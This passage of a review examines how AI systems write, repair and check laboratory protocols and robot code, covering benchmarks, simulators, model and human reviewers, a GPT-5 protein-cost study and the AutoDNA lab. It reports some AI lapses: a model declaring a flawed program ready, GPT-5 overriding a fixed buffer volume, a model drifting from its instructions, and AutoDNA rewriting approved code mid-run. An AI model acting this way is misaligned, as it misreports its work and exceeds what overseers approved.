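| Missing step | 78.4 / 38.9 | 81.8 / 39.3 | 80.0 / 39.1 | 93.8 / 44.4 |
| Contradiction between steps | 54.4 / 56.2 | 49.2 / 57.4 | 59.2 / 64.0 | 66.8 / 72.4 |
| Vague instruction | 47.4 / 25.3 | 48.8 / 30.5 | 49.6 / 30.6 | 64.2 / 35.3 |
| Average | 64.9 / 45.4 | 64.2 / 46.8 | 66.9 / 46.9 | 77.6 / 54.0 |

Claude Opus 5, the best of the plain language models, named the error correctly about two times in three. Its repair score was 45.4, which it could get by fixing about 45% of the protocols completely and failing on the rest, or by half-fixing about 91% of them. Either way, a laboratory that accepted its repairs without review would run many flawed protocols.

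The systems recognised most missing steps, but their scores for repairing them were around 40. It is fairly easy to notice that a protocol uses a dye solution nobody has made. Writing the missing step is harder because it requires a quantity of powder, a volume of water and perhaps a mixing time, which the rest of the protocol may not contain.

Vague instructions have the lowest repair scores, which may be partly due to how the test was scored. If a step specifies only "an appropriate amount" and nothing else in the protocol settles the volume, the sensible response is to ask the scientist. LabCompiler is designed to leave such gaps open for a person to clarify. But the judges compared each repair with a reference protocol that contained the original number, so a system that asked could score lower than one that guessed well, even though asking would be safer in a laboratory.

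Every protocol in the test also contained an error, so the results don't show how often these systems would change a protocol that was already right. LabCompiler has a check against unnecessary changes, but measuring the false-alarm rate would require including correct protocols in the test, as the error-spotting task in BioProBench does.

### How much the memory adds

Without its memory of past cases, LabCompiler scored 46.9 on repair, barely above Codex at about 46.8. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the model LabCompiler used, scored 35.9 when it answered directly, so the software around it added 11 points. Some of that gain came from repeated attempts. LabCompiler checks its repair against the original protocol and tries again if the check fails, up to 12 times. In a separate comparison on 400 protocols, a single attempt scored 40.9 and repeated attempts scored 47.0. Repair of contradictions between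 steps improved most, perhaps because a checker can find them by comparing two parts of the text. Repair of missing steps improved by less than two points.

LabCompiler builds its memory from the 400 practice protocols. It tries to repair each one, compares its answer with the correct version and records a general lesson. Li and colleagues freeze these notes before the test. Fifty practice cases of each kind raised the repair score to 50.1, and a hundred raised it to 54.0.

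This is a real gain, but the comparison was uneven because the competing models had no practice, and the same procedure produced both the practice errors and the test errors. A fairer comparison would give Claude Opus 5 or Codex the same notes.

The tests on natural errors partly address this worry. Li and colleagues collected 259 faulty protocols from teams in iGEM, an international student competition in synthetic biology. Experts identified and corrected the mistakes, and none of these protocols went into the memory. The memory still raised LabCompiler's accuracy at naming the error from 54.4% to 76.8%, and its repair score from 45.8 to 55.5. This suggests that the memory contains something more useful than the quirks of the planted errors.

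However, the student protocols are tidier than a random sample would be, because the experts kept only those with one clear main defect of the four kinds and a correction they could defend. They would have excluded a protocol with three small errors, or one that two experts would correct differently. The count of 259 also doesn't measure how common errors are in student protocols, let alone in protocols that an AI writes.

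*BenchBench-Protocol* (Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) contains 149 questions based on changes that working scientists made to published protocols for their own experiments. The study comes from Benchling, which runs a platform where scientists store and edit protocols. A good answer has to account for how a change affects later steps. For example, if a scientist doubles the volume in each well, the plate may overflow when it shakes.

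In *K-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 5 earned 59.2% of the available credit, and eight other models earned between 34.1% and 47.1%. Even with its best answer from ten attempts at each question, Opus 5 would still miss about a quarter of the credit. The team chose hard tasks and didn't test people on them, so it is unclear how a competent scientist would score. The paper points out that using realistic tasks meant giving up a clean answer key, because the change a scientist actually made is one workable solution and there may be others.

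### Code that runs and code that does the right thing

Li and colleagues tested the translation into machine commands separately, using 100 protocols that experts had reviewed. The experts divided the work into 643 units, each a group of related actions that one device or one person could carry out. They assigned 376 units to machines and 267 to people.

In a test on 50 protocols, LabCompiler's intermediate representation scored between 94.6 and 96.4 out of 100 for keeping the operations, the details and the relations between steps. The team also reworded each protocol in ten ways without changing its meaning, for instance by converting units or rearranging sentences, and the resulting representations still agreed closely with the originals. Most of the problems came later in the translation, when the software had to choose a device and write code for it.

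The table shows three measures. Routing is the share of all units that the system assigned to a suitable device or, where appropriate, to a person. Executability is the share of machine units whose code passed the device's checks. Fidelity is a score from two language-model judges for whether the code carries out the intended experiment. The last column is fidelity divided by executability, a rough measure of how good the code that passed the checks was.

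| System | Routing (%) | Executability (%) | Fidelity (0–100) | Fidelity of runnable code, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LabCompiler | 74.7 | 63.3 | 53.8 | 85 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 62.6 | 50.4 | 46.4 | 92 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63.2 | 48.2 | 42.3 | 88 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro alone | 47.7 | 29.4 | 25.5 | 87 |

LabCompiler produced executable code for 63.3% of machine units and had an average fidelity score of 53.8. A unit without executable code gets zero for fidelity and still counts in the average, so most of the lost fidelity comes from code that never passed its checks. The remaining loss, about 9.5 points, comes from flaws in code that did pass. This gap isn't the share of programs that ran but did the wrong experiment, because it could mean that about 15% of the runnable units were completely wrong or that most of them had a small defect.

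LabCompiler got more units to run than Claude Opus 5, but the estimate in the last column suggests that Claude's runnable code was a little more faithful. This may be because LabCompiler got some difficult units to run that Claude did not. The estimate is only approximate, since Li and colleagues averaged the scores protocol by protocol, but it suggests that making code executable and making it faithful are partly separate skills.

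The smaller loss matters more to a laboratory, because code that passes its checks but does the wrong thing can produce an error that nobody notices. If the code fails its checks, somebody finds out before the robot moves, and the failure mostly wastes time.

The judges checked each program for the correct actions, the required conditions and the right order. Suppose the protocol says to add blue dye, wait 30 minutes and then measure the colour. A program that draws from the red reservoir performs the wrong action, one that waits 30 seconds breaks a condition, and one that measures before adding the dye gets the order wrong. Simulators don't test for these errors, as the missed eighteenth well showed, so all three programs could pass a simulation.

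The percentages are for individual units, and an experiment usually has several. The 100 protocols averaged just under four machine units each. If every unit had a 63.3% chance of running, independently of the others, only about 16% of four-unit protocols would run on machines from start to finish. Failures probably cluster in difficult protocols, so the true share is likely higher. LabCompiler can hand some failed units to a person, so the experiment can still be completed with more manual work.

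Jiang and colleagues wrote 294 tasks based on 98 reference protocols and scored the complete programs that AI models wrote for them. They checked whether each program was valid Python, whether its settings matched the written procedure, and whether the robot maker's software would accept it. General-purpose models scored between 77 and 86 out of 100 for quality, but at most 35.0% of their programs passed all three checks, since a program that looks competent to a reader can still contain errors such as putting two plates in the same slot.

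ProtoPilot passed 96.6% of the time. On a smaller set of 34 tasks for an Opentrons robot, it passed 30, while Opentrons' own AI tool passed 11. ProtoPilot's developers designed the benchmark, so its lead may shrink on tasks that someone else chooses. The study also isn't independent of the one by Li and colleagues, since Yankai Jiang and Lei Bai co-wrote both. Still, the results suggest that software built around a model can remove many of the formatting and hardware mistakes the model makes by itself.

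### Judges, missing liquids and newer models

Language models marked much of this work, sometimes including their own answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro was one of the two judges for Li and colleagues and also one of the systems they tested. The other judge, GPT-5.5, comes from the same company as GPT-5.6 Sol. Sivakumar and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Terra to mark all nine models, including itself. A judge might favour answers written in its own style, or miss an error because it makes the same one, such as wrongly treating a dye as soluble in oil.

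Li and colleagues checked their judges against eight experts, who marked 30% of the answers without knowing which system had written them or how the judges had marked them. The experts' average scores were within two points of the judges' averages. This makes a large overall bias unlikely, but averages can agree even when individual marks don't, because a mark that is too high on one protocol can cancel one that is too low on another. Liu and colleagues measured agreement on individual cases, though for a narrower task. Their judge only had to decide whether a model's explanation matched the known error, and it agreed with human experts in 94% of 200 cases.

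Li and colleagues could check automatically, without a judge, whether a system had named the right kind of error and whether code had passed its simulator. Claude Opus 5's scores of 64.9% for naming errors and 50.4% for executability are therefore more reliable than its repair and fidelity scores, which depend on a judge.

The tests of LabCompiler moved no liquid, so their scores could not reflect physical faults such as a loose tip or a dye too thick to pipette accurately. Jiang and colleagues ran some of ProtoPilot's programs on real equipment. In a simple test, bacteria grew in all 96 wells that should have had them and in none of the blanks. In a harder test, the goal was to make 16 planned variants of the genes for two light-producing proteins, and sequencing confirmed 15 of them. In another experiment, the first attempt at a step failed, which was easy to see because colonies grew on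 a control plate that should have stayed empty. ProtoPilot revised the protocol, and the second attempt worked. These runs show that AI-written code can carry out real experiments successfully, but there were too few of them to give an error rate.

LabCompiler's stages also had separate tests, one of how well it repaired faulty protocols and another of how well it turned expert-reviewed protocols into code. Multiplying the two scores doesn't give the combined error rate, because a wrong volume that survives the repair stage could go into the code and still earn full marks for fidelity. Laboratories most need to know how many faulty protocols become runnable code with the fault still in it, and the separate scores don't measure that.

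Refusals can also lower a model's score, so a low score can reflect caution as well as lack of skill. In the UK re-run of LABBench2, GPT-5.2 scored lower because it declined about 40% of a set of 14 DNA-cloning tasks on biosecurity grounds. Sivakumar and colleagues also gave zero for refusals. Two models with the same score may therefore behave quite differently in a laboratory.

These comparisons go up to Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and developers have since released newer models. Scores on ProtocolQA rose quickly, so the newer models probably make fewer mistakes. The older results are still relevant because, according to R&D World, the general version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 passes flagged life-science queries to Opus 5. Selected US organisations can get a less restricted version through a verification programme. A scientist using the general version might therefore get one protocol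 from Fable 5.1 and the next from Opus 5, with a different chance of error in each.

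## Tests of automatic checks before a run

A laboratory can tolerate frequent mistakes from a model if something catches them before the robot moves. Software can check the instruction file against a schema, apply a compiler's rules or run a simulation. A second AI model or a person can also read the instructions. Research groups have tested all of these checks, mostly in combination, and each kind misses different faults.

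### One protocol with three faults

Suppose a scientist wants to measure the colour of the blue dye after half an hour. A robot adds 100 µL to each of 17 wells, and another machine seals the plate with film to stop evaporation. An incubator holds the plate at 25 °C for 30 minutes. A separate machine peels off the film, and a robot arm carries the plate to a reader, which measures the colour.

An AI system writes the instructions and makes three mistakes. One transfer has no volume, no command opens the reader before the arm arrives with the plate, and the incubation lasts 3 minutes.

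| Check | Transfer with no volume | Plate pushed into a closed reader | 3 minutes instead of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schema check | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| Compiler rules | Caught | Caught if a rule covers the reader's door | Missed, unless a rule sets a minimum time |
| Simulation | Usually caught, since the command can't run | Caught if the simulator includes the reader | Missed |
| Second AI model | Probably caught | Uncertain | Possibly caught |
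| Person | Probably caught | Uncertain | Possibly caught |

The schema check accepts the short incubation because 3 minutes is a valid time. A compiler or simulator can detect the closed reader only if it includes a description of the reader. A simulator that models only the pipetting robot will not show the arm hitting the reader.

If the short incubation is only in the code, a reviewer can find the mistake by comparing the code's 3 minutes with the written protocol's 30. If the written protocol also has 3 minutes, the reviewer has to know that this dye needs 30 minutes to catch the mistake.

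### Rules and device software

The benchmark by Jiang and colleagues, described earlier, used three checks that need no judgement. The first tested whether the program was valid Python. The second compared the program's settings with the written procedure, which would catch a 3-minute incubation if the procedure specified 30. The third used the robot maker's software to check for two items in one deck slot, volumes outside the pipette's range and containers that didn't fit.

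A program can follow the protocol closely and still fail these checks. GPT-5.5 scored 98.3% for fidelity to the protocol, but only 17.7% of its programs passed all three checks. ProtoPilot, the team's own system, scored 94.1% for fidelity, and nearly all its programs passed. ProtoPilot tests its code against the device software as it writes, which probably explains much of its lead in pass rate. Across four makes of robot, with 34 tasks on each, its pass rate ranged from 85% to 91%, while that of a rival system, LabScript-AI, ranged from 9% to 56%.

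Fixed rules can also do the last part of the translation. In *Dual-Agent Framework for Cross-Model Verified Translation of Natural-Language Protocols*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) had a language model turn prose into a structured list of steps, then used fixed rules to turn each step into commands for their robot. One instruction to wash a plate four times became 34 commands. When the team asked GPT-5 to write the commands directly, it was slower and less accurate, mostly because it broke the robot's requirements for pipette tips and positions or put steps in the wrong order. When the fixed rules wrote the commands, almost every remaining error came from the model's reading of the prose.

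AutoLabs, the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's system for a chemistry robot called Big Kahuna, uses rules for the final file but has no formal schema before that. The language model's written instructions include the robot's limits. In *AutoLabs*, Panapitiya, Saldanha and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee the model will comply, particularly in long conversations, where they saw it stop following its instructions. They therefore added a stage in which a model checks the steps, and a person verifies them before the robot runs.

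### Simulating the whole laboratory

*PRISM* tested a simulator that covers a group of machines. The laboratory's control software first checks that each instruction has its required fields and refers to a machine that exists and can do the job. The program then runs in a virtual copy of the laboratory. The simulator reports an error if objects collide, the arm reaches for a missing plate, or a position is out of reach. The model receives the error in plain English and tries again.

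The team gave six language models the steps of a routine test using PCR, a standard way of copying DNA, and asked for a robot program. The correct program had 18 actions. GPT-5 got it right on the first attempt. The programs from the other five models, made by Anthropic and Google, did not open the thermocycler (the machine that heats and cools the samples) or the plate reader before inserting the plate, which could have damaged the equipment in a real laboratory.

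The simulator caught these mistakes every time. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had a working program by the second run. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash took three runs because they corrected only the instance named in the error message and left the same mistake elsewhere.

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite also passed the simulation on its third run, but its program never peeled the seal off the plate. The simulator reported no error because the machines could perform every movement, but the plate reader needs an unsealed plate to give correct results. A researcher noticed the missing step, and the model added it.

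All six models also wrote programs for staining cells, and these passed the simulation on the first attempt. The models used different values for room temperature, from 22 to 25 °C. When asked to store a plate at 4 °C indefinitely, GPT-5 set the incubator for 24 hours and left a note telling the researcher to adjust it. The other models left the storage for a person to arrange. These choices may be harmless, but like the 3-minute incubation, they are values that the machine accepts even though the scientist never chose them.

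To test whether a model could manage without the simulator, the team gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a flawed plan that would put two plates in the plate reader at once. On review, the model found the conflict and moved one plate, but this blocked a position the other plate needed. It found and fixed that problem too. It then declared the program ready, although the doors were still closed and some plates were turned the wrong way.

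This is a single case with one model. The simulator test was also small, with one starting program per model, so it shows which faults a simulator can find but gives little evidence of how often it would find them. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may well handle the doors correctly.

Argonne ran a PCR program on real machines. The wells that should have produced a signal did, the control wells stayed at background level, and the readings were consistent with those a scientist got by hand. The instructions to the models called for only two test wells and two controls. The team did not run the cell-staining programs on real machines because the laboratory lacked a plate washer and a suitable microscope.

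### A model as the reviewer

PRISM checks the plan before any code is written. It uses four copies of the same model, each with different instructions. One searches for a published method, another writes the plan, a third lists the plan's faults and a fourth corrects them. The team compared this arrangement with a single copy doing everything, using five models and two styles of instruction, one detailed and one loose. They tested all 20 combinations, each with up to three rounds of correction.

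Only five of the 20 produced a correct plan, four with GPT-5 and one with Claude Opus 4.1. Some of the other 15 had only minor formatting faults. In several cases the corrections made the plan worse by adding unnecessary steps or changing correct ones. The comparison favoured GPT-5 somewhat, because the reference answer was a GPT-5 plan that a biologist had approved.

*PRISM* concludes that separating the roles improved accuracy for most of the other models, but the scores in its preprint don't support this for the PCR plan. Among the four models from Anthropic and Google, separate roles raised the score in two of eight comparisons, lowered it in five and made no difference in one. The case for separate roles is stronger on the longer cell-staining plan, where single models often left out reagents or put steps in the wrong order, but the team did not score that test.

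AutoLabs provides more data on review by a model. Panapitiya and colleagues wrote five chemistry experiments, from a simple set of calibration samples to a timed reaction across two plates. The correct procedures had 6 to 21 steps. The team ran 20 versions of the system ten times each, using two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3-mini.

Some versions used a guided check, which tested for one known type of error at a time, such as a chemical without its own step. Others used an unguided check, in which a model read the whole procedure for any mistake and could revise it up to five times. The study's preprint, *AutoLabs* (2025), reports that guided checks mainly improved the choice of steps, while unguided checks mainly improved the amounts of each chemical. The unguided check reduced the error in amounts by 37% in one set-up and by more than half in the others.

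One recurring mistake shows why amounts were difficult. An experiment called for a 1% solution of an ingredient, and GPT-4o treated the solution as the pure ingredient, while the reasoning model interpreted the instruction correctly. A schema check would accept GPT-4o's resulting volume because it is a number with a unit.

The unguided check always used a reasoning model, even when GPT-4o had written the procedure, so part of the improvement probably came from using a better model. That model might have done as well by writing the procedure itself.

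### Whether two models miss the same faults

Adding a reviewer helps most when its mistakes are independent of the writer's. Suppose a model leaves a fault in 20 of every 100 protocols, and a reviewer misses 20% of faults overall. If their mistakes are independent, four faulty protocols will get through. But nearly all 20 could get through if the reviewer misses the same things the writer did. The reviewer's miss rate on the faults the writer tends to make therefore matters more than its overall miss rate.

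To test this, Choi and colleagues chose 30 protocols from 1,000 they had found online, all for ELISA, a common laboratory test that uses antibodies to detect a substance. Seven models took turns translating the protocols, and three took turns reviewing the translations. The reviewer received the original text, the structured steps and the robot commands, and checked the translation for missing steps, wrong values and wrong order. If it rejected a translation, it gave its reasons and the translating model tried again, with up to three attempts in all.

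Accuracy hardly changed when GPT-5 or Meta's Llama 4 Maverick was the reviewer, but it rose for all seven translators when Claude Sonnet 4.6 was. The table gives approximate accuracy for the six translators with published figures.

| Translator | Before review (%) | After review by Claude Sonnet 4.6 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 99.8 | 100 |
| GPT-4.1 | 93 | 95 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 40 | 70–80 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 40 | 70–80 |
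| Llama 3.3 70B | 20 | 35–40 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 7 | 13 |

Using a different model as the reviewer was not enough. GPT-5 was the best translator in the study, but its reviews did not improve translations by the Llama models, which come from another company. Choi and colleagues conclude that the reviewer has to be sufficiently critical, and that GPT-5 and Llama 4 Maverick approved translations too readily. That can't be the whole explanation, since both reviewers also rejected many of the weaker models' translations three times in a row. Their feedback may have been too vague to act on. A rejection is still useful in a laboratory because it stops a bad protocol from running.

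The study also reports that models gained almost nothing from reviewing their own work, but the evidence for this is weak. GPT-5's translations were already 99.8% accurate, so its self-review had little to fix. The only other model to review itself was Llama 4 Maverick, whose reviews didn't help any other translator either. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the one effective reviewer, never translated a protocol, so the study can't show whether it would have caught its own mistakes as well as it caught those of other models.

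Even Claude eventually passed about 40% of GPT-4.1 nano's translations, although nano's translations averaged only about 13% accuracy after correction. If both figures cover the same 30 protocols, the translations that passed can't have averaged much more than 30%, even if all the rejected ones scored zero. The scoring may exaggerate the problem because it deducts marks for extra steps, but a laboratory should not treat a pass from such a reviewer as proof that the translation is right.

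The best evidence that different models overlook the same things comes from PRISM, where five models from two companies all left out the step of opening a machine's door. Using one of these models to review another might not have helped. The cause may be the task more than the models. Most of the laboratory's machines don't need opening, and anyone who learned the pattern from those would probably forget the exceptions.

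A checker can also miss an error if it relies on the same faulty information as the planner. In PRISM's detailed instructions, the planner and the critic received the same list of volumes. If a number in that list were wrong, the critic would still confirm that the plan matched the list. The reviewer in Choi and colleagues' system likewise treats the original protocol as correct.

A direct test of independence would plant known faults, give each one to both models and count how many both missed. These studies instead measured how much the final result improved, which also depends on how well the first model responds to criticism. Until someone runs the direct test, combining different methods seems safer than adding more language models. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 detected two plates heading for the same place but missed the doors, which the simulator caught. The simulator had no information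 about the seal.

### What human reviewers miss

A person made the final check in most of this work, and the AutoLabs team tested how much that helped. *Inside AutoLabs* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) reports that an expert engineer working with the system got much better results than the system did alone. But the expert failed to notice absent stirring commands, settings for vial caps on the wrong plate, and an unwanted delay that ruined a timed experiment. The delay closely resembles the short incubation in the dye example. Both are ordinary instructions with permitted values, and a reader has to think through the whole experiment to see what is wrong.

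When non-experts answered the system's questions, the procedures were less accurate than when the system worked without human input. A laboratory that requires human approval therefore needs to decide whose approval counts, especially if the AI is meant to let people without robotics training use the machines.

Accounts of how well AutoLabs worked also differ. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory announced that AutoLabs had translated the experiments successfully "in every instance". Rock-Torcivia reports that the robot's software always loaded the files for four of the five experiments and sometimes had trouble with the fifth, and that the robot fully carried out two. Both accounts can be accurate if translating an experiment successfully means producing a usable set of steps, but only the physical runs test whether the steps work.

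Choi and colleagues successfully ran two procedures on their robot, a simple dispensing task and a colour test for protein in five batches of serum. They reported only runs in which the reviewer had approved the first translation, so these trials didn't test whether a corrected translation works in practice.

Some faults don't exist until the experiment starts. When colonies appeared on ProtoPilot's control plate, the system attributed them partly to an antibiotic that had lost its effect. That fault would make the plate fail even if the program were perfect. Control samples check for this kind of fault, but they reveal it only after the laboratory has used the materials.

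### Feasible experiments and dangerous ones

Like AutoDNA's simulation, these checks test whether an experiment will run as written, but none of them alone tests whether the experiment is dangerous. PRISM's simulator doesn't model liquids, chemical reactions or biology.

Jiang and colleagues report a score called "bio safety", on which ProtoPilot got 87.8% and general-purpose models got between 48% and 66%. They don't define it in the text. It could refer to avoiding contamination between samples, protecting laboratory staff or something else. The tasks were also adapted from established protocols, so a high score wouldn't show that the system can recognise an experiment that nobody should run.

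A second model or a human reviewer could consider danger, but only if asked to and told what the experiment is for. Choi and colleagues' reviewer looks for missing steps, wrong values and wrong order, so it would approve an accurate translation of a harmful protocol. PRISM's human reviewer confirms that the program does what the user requested. A language model asked about hazards might still miss them. PRISM cites a benchmark on everyday laboratory safety in which leading models missed critical hazards more than 30% of the time, though those models are now old.

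Better checks make any protocol more likely to work, including a harmful one. A simulator that flags a missing command to open the thermocycler in a model's protocol helps someone with bad intentions as much as a student copying a harmless gene. A laboratory that relies on these checks still needs to screen protocols for potential harm, using separate criteria and a reviewer who can refuse an experiment even if it would run perfectly.

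## Reports from laboratories where AI designs the experiments

Most tests so far ended when a program passed its checks, or included only a few short runs on real equipment. Two groups have reported much longer runs. In Boston, OpenAI's GPT-5 designed protein-making experiments for Ginkgo Bioworks' cloud laboratory over six months, choosing what went into each well while people wrote the machines' instructions. In Shanghai, AutoDNA ran a single experiment for more than eight days, and its agents also wrote the instructions.

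### GPT-5 fills in a plate

Cell-free protein synthesis makes proteins without living cells. Scientists break cells open, keep the extract, and mix it with salts, sugars, many other reagents, and DNA that encodes the protein. The ingredients interact, so people mostly improve the mixture by trying many versions. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, GPT-5's task was to lower the cost per gram of one protein, which glows green. Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* explains that the glow gives a fast, unambiguous signal.

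GPT-5 filled in a structured file describing one 384-well plate, but it never controlled a machine. The file assigned 78 mixtures to four wells each and left the other 72 wells for controls and samples of known concentration. A schema check tested the layout, the number of repeats, and whether each reagent was in stock and within its permitted volume. Software written by Ginkgo's staff then converted the file into runs of a workflow, also written by the staff, for dispensers, incubators and plate readers. In a dye experiment with the same set-up, GPT-5 could have specified 80 µL of dye instead of 100 µL, but it could not have sent the plate to a different machine or skipped the colour reading.

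At each step the team generated twice as many designs as it needed, because some failed the check. If enough designs passed to fill the plates, the failure rate could have been anything up to half. The paper's main text doesn't give the number of rejected designs, so it's hard to tell how much difference the schema made.

### Noisy wells and two flawed plates

According to the paper, the laboratory ran 480 plates with 29,527 different mixtures over six steps, though the counts for the individual steps add up to only 28,008. The paper's discussion and OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) also give larger totals of about 580 plates and 36,000 mixtures, which may include follow-up tests. The earlier cost benchmark came from Michael Jewett's laboratory, which tried 1,231 mixtures for *Design-driven optimization of low-cost reagent formulations*.

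Early on, wells that should have been identical gave very different amounts of protein. Their coefficient of variation (the standard deviation as a percentage of the average) was above 40%. Averaging four wells still leaves an uncertainty of about 20%, enough to make a worse mixture look better. GPT-5 pointed out the variation in its notes on the data, and staff traced it to the reagent stocks. Some were too concentrated for the dispenser to measure accurately, and others formed solid particles. After staff diluted or replaced them, the median variation on a plate fell to 17%, though one in ten of the initially screened plates still had 30% or more. Checking GPT-5's file could not have revealed the problem with the stocks, because the volumes in the file were correct.

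Incubation times also varied from the planned 20 hours. Plates sometimes stayed in for up to 30 hours when the laboratory was busy, and some sets got 6 hours with shaking. For the first three steps, GPT-5 received only the protein yields. From the fourth step, the team also sent it the actual incubation times, reagent batch numbers, control results and liquid-handling errors. Without that information, GPT-5 could easily have attributed the effect of a bad transfer to the mixture and avoided that mixture in the next round.

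The team found two plates with fundamental design flaws after running them. In one, GPT-5 tried to change the fixed volume of a buffer to make room for other reagents, so the wells received more than the intended 20 µL of liquid. Staff added a rule to the schema to prevent this. In the other, GPT-5 wrote code that converted nanolitres to microlitres by dividing by a million instead of a thousand. The wells contained only two sugars and produced no protein.

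The paper argues that such errors were rare because they affected only two of 480 plates, or 0.4%. They may well have been, since a fixed format leaves less room for mistakes than free-form code. But 0.4% is a minimum, because subtler errors could have gone unnoticed. A whole plate without protein is easy to spot. If the conversion error had only halved one ingredient, the wells would probably still have glowed, and GPT-5 would have designed the next round using results from mixtures it hadn't specified.

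During the first three steps, the team also told a language model to act as a principal investigator (the scientist in charge of a laboratory) and to critique and score the designs. The best mixtures came from both high-scoring and low-scoring designs, and costs kept falling in the next two steps, when the team used no scores. This adds to the doubts about relying on a second model's approval, though it isn't a controlled comparison.

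### Who earned the 40% saving

The cheapest mixture made the protein for $422 a gram, 40% below the $698 in Jewett's published results, and produced 27% more protein per litre. The automated runs found promising candidates, but these figures come from manual tests of those candidates in small tubes, where the mixture yielded 3.04 grams per litre. In the robot's 384-well plates, the same mixture yielded 0.29 grams per litre, compared with roughly 0.25 for Jewett's. More oxygen reaches the liquid in the tubes, which probably explains most of the difference between tubes and plates.

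GPT-5's share of the saving is harder to work out. A litre of Jewett's mixture cost $1,676, and the paper's figures imply about $1,280 for the new one. Roughly $330 of the $390 difference came from using less cell extract and DNA, the two most expensive ingredients. The staff's workflow dispensed a fixed amount of each into every well, so GPT-5 apparently didn't choose those amounts. It did choose the other reagents, which had to produce more protein from less extract, and that is an achievement. But staff also improved the extract and the DNA after the third step.

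The largest improvement came in the fourth step, which used the better extract and DNA and also gave GPT-5 internet access, a computer, data-analysis tools and Jewett's paper. Nobody tested these changes separately. *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) quotes Jewett calling the new recipe "broadly similar" to his own. But before it saw his paper, GPT-5 had suggested a cheaper class of ingredient that was central to his savings.

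Ginkgo and OpenAI also chose the problem together, and staff decided which of GPT-5's suggested reagents to buy. When the team tried one of the new mixtures on twelve other proteins, it made nine in detectable amounts, and only six of those showed up on a standard gel. OpenAI lists the reliance on one protein as a limitation and acknowledges that people had to improve the protocol and handle reagents.

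### From a request to instrument code in AutoDNA

In their preprint *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe AutoDNA, a system meant to remove more of this human preparation. They object that most autonomous laboratories need scientists to configure instruments, write procedures and set the rules for improving them. AutoDNA divides these jobs among six AI agents. A planner designs the experiment with help from three agents that search the literature, track the reagent stock and suggest reasons for poor results. A programming agent writes the instrument code, and another agent schedules the code, runs it and checks the results.

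The programming agent first reads each machine's technical documents and turns each function into an "atomic service", a Python command with a plain-language description. A machine that heats samples, for example, has one command to set the temperature and another to start. The agent needed these commands to write working code. Without them, it wrote vague pseudocode that no instrument could run.

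This comes closer than BPL or LabCompiler to an AI devising its own control language. People designed Python, but the model derives the laboratory commands from manuals. If it misread a duration in seconds as minutes, every program that used the command could repeat the mistake. A reviewer would have to check the commands against the manuals as well as the programs against the protocol. Wu and colleagues don't report how many commands were wrong on the first attempt.

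In one demonstration, a user asked for a test that detects particular DNA sequences, with a fluorescence reading every five minutes, and specified the reading that would count as positive. The planner produced three steps: mix, incubate and measure. The programming agent turned them into movements of pipettes, tubes and a robot arm. It added a command to close the tubes before heating, although the user hadn't mentioned lids. It also detected that its code had left out a transfer, so the machines would have heated and measured empty wells. After the correction, the system classified all eight samples the same way a manual test did.

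The lid command is a good example of an AI filling a gap in a prose protocol. It also makes review harder, because someone comparing the code with the request would find a command nobody had asked for and would need enough laboratory knowledge to see that it belonged there.

The version of the study that *Nature* published in November 2026 includes the code simulation mentioned earlier. The Chinese news site 新浪网 (Sina), in *刚刚，上海交大AI原生实验室AutoDNA登上Nature* (2026), reports that the simulation tracks liquid volumes and checks instrument settings and the positions of tubes and plates. In one experiment, the simulation caught an attempt to take a reading before the sample was in the instrument.

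### Eight days of DNA storage

In its longest demonstration, AutoDNA encoded a short quotation as 78 DNA strands, made and sequenced them, and decoded the result. In the preprint, the cycle took 162.9 hours and 9,365 hardware steps. The *Nature* version reports 203.5 hours and 11,382 steps, and the system recovered the text exactly.

Finishing a run of 11,382 steps is impressive. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of ruining the experiment, only about a third of such runs would succeed. Either AutoDNA's steps are quite reliable, or the system and its staff are good at recovering from faults, or this run was lucky. One successful run isn't enough to tell which.

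The text can be recovered exactly even if some strands are wrong. In the preprint's synthesis test, the system added each DNA letter correctly about 97.7% of the time, so only about 83% of eight-letter strands were complete. The storage scheme tolerates such errors because it has many molecules of each strand to read and includes an error-correcting letter. An experiment without this redundancy, such as a single measurement of a rare sample, would be much more vulnerable to errors.

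In other demonstrations, the agents improved the method for making DNA over several rounds by trying different buffers, concentrations and reaction times, and matched published results from human experts. EconoTimes' *Shanghai Jiao Tong's AutoDNA Coordinates Work Across More Than 20 Types* (2026) adds that the system found a cancer mutation that clinical testing had also found, and ran several protocols together 3.2 times as fast as before.

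AutoDNA can also change a program during a run so that users can share equipment. When one experiment needed a heater that another was using, the programming agent rewrote the code to use a different machine that could hold the same temperature. The change saved time and probably made no difference to a simple incubation. But if someone had approved the original program, that approval would not have covered the commands that ran. AutoDNA also saves successful procedures and reuses them, as it did with DNA synthesis in the storage experiment, so an unnoticed fault in a saved procedure would recur in later work.

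Accounts differ on how much people helped. According to the preprint, the storage run involved no manual intervention except restocking reagents. Sina adds that people regularly cleared away waste. Turner's longer list of human help, given earlier, comes from the *Nature* version. These accounts may partly describe different runs, or authors may distinguish maintenance from intervention differently.

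### Lucks's objection and Chen's reply

Julius Lucks, a synthetic biologist, questioned whether AutoDNA has enough human oversight. "You can't keep track of it," he told *Nature*'s Heidi Ledford, in a remark that Turner quotes. He argued that a person needs to stay in the loop. Co-author Haibo Chen replied that the laboratory would need the dedicated plan described earlier, with human authorisation and a way to pause experiments.

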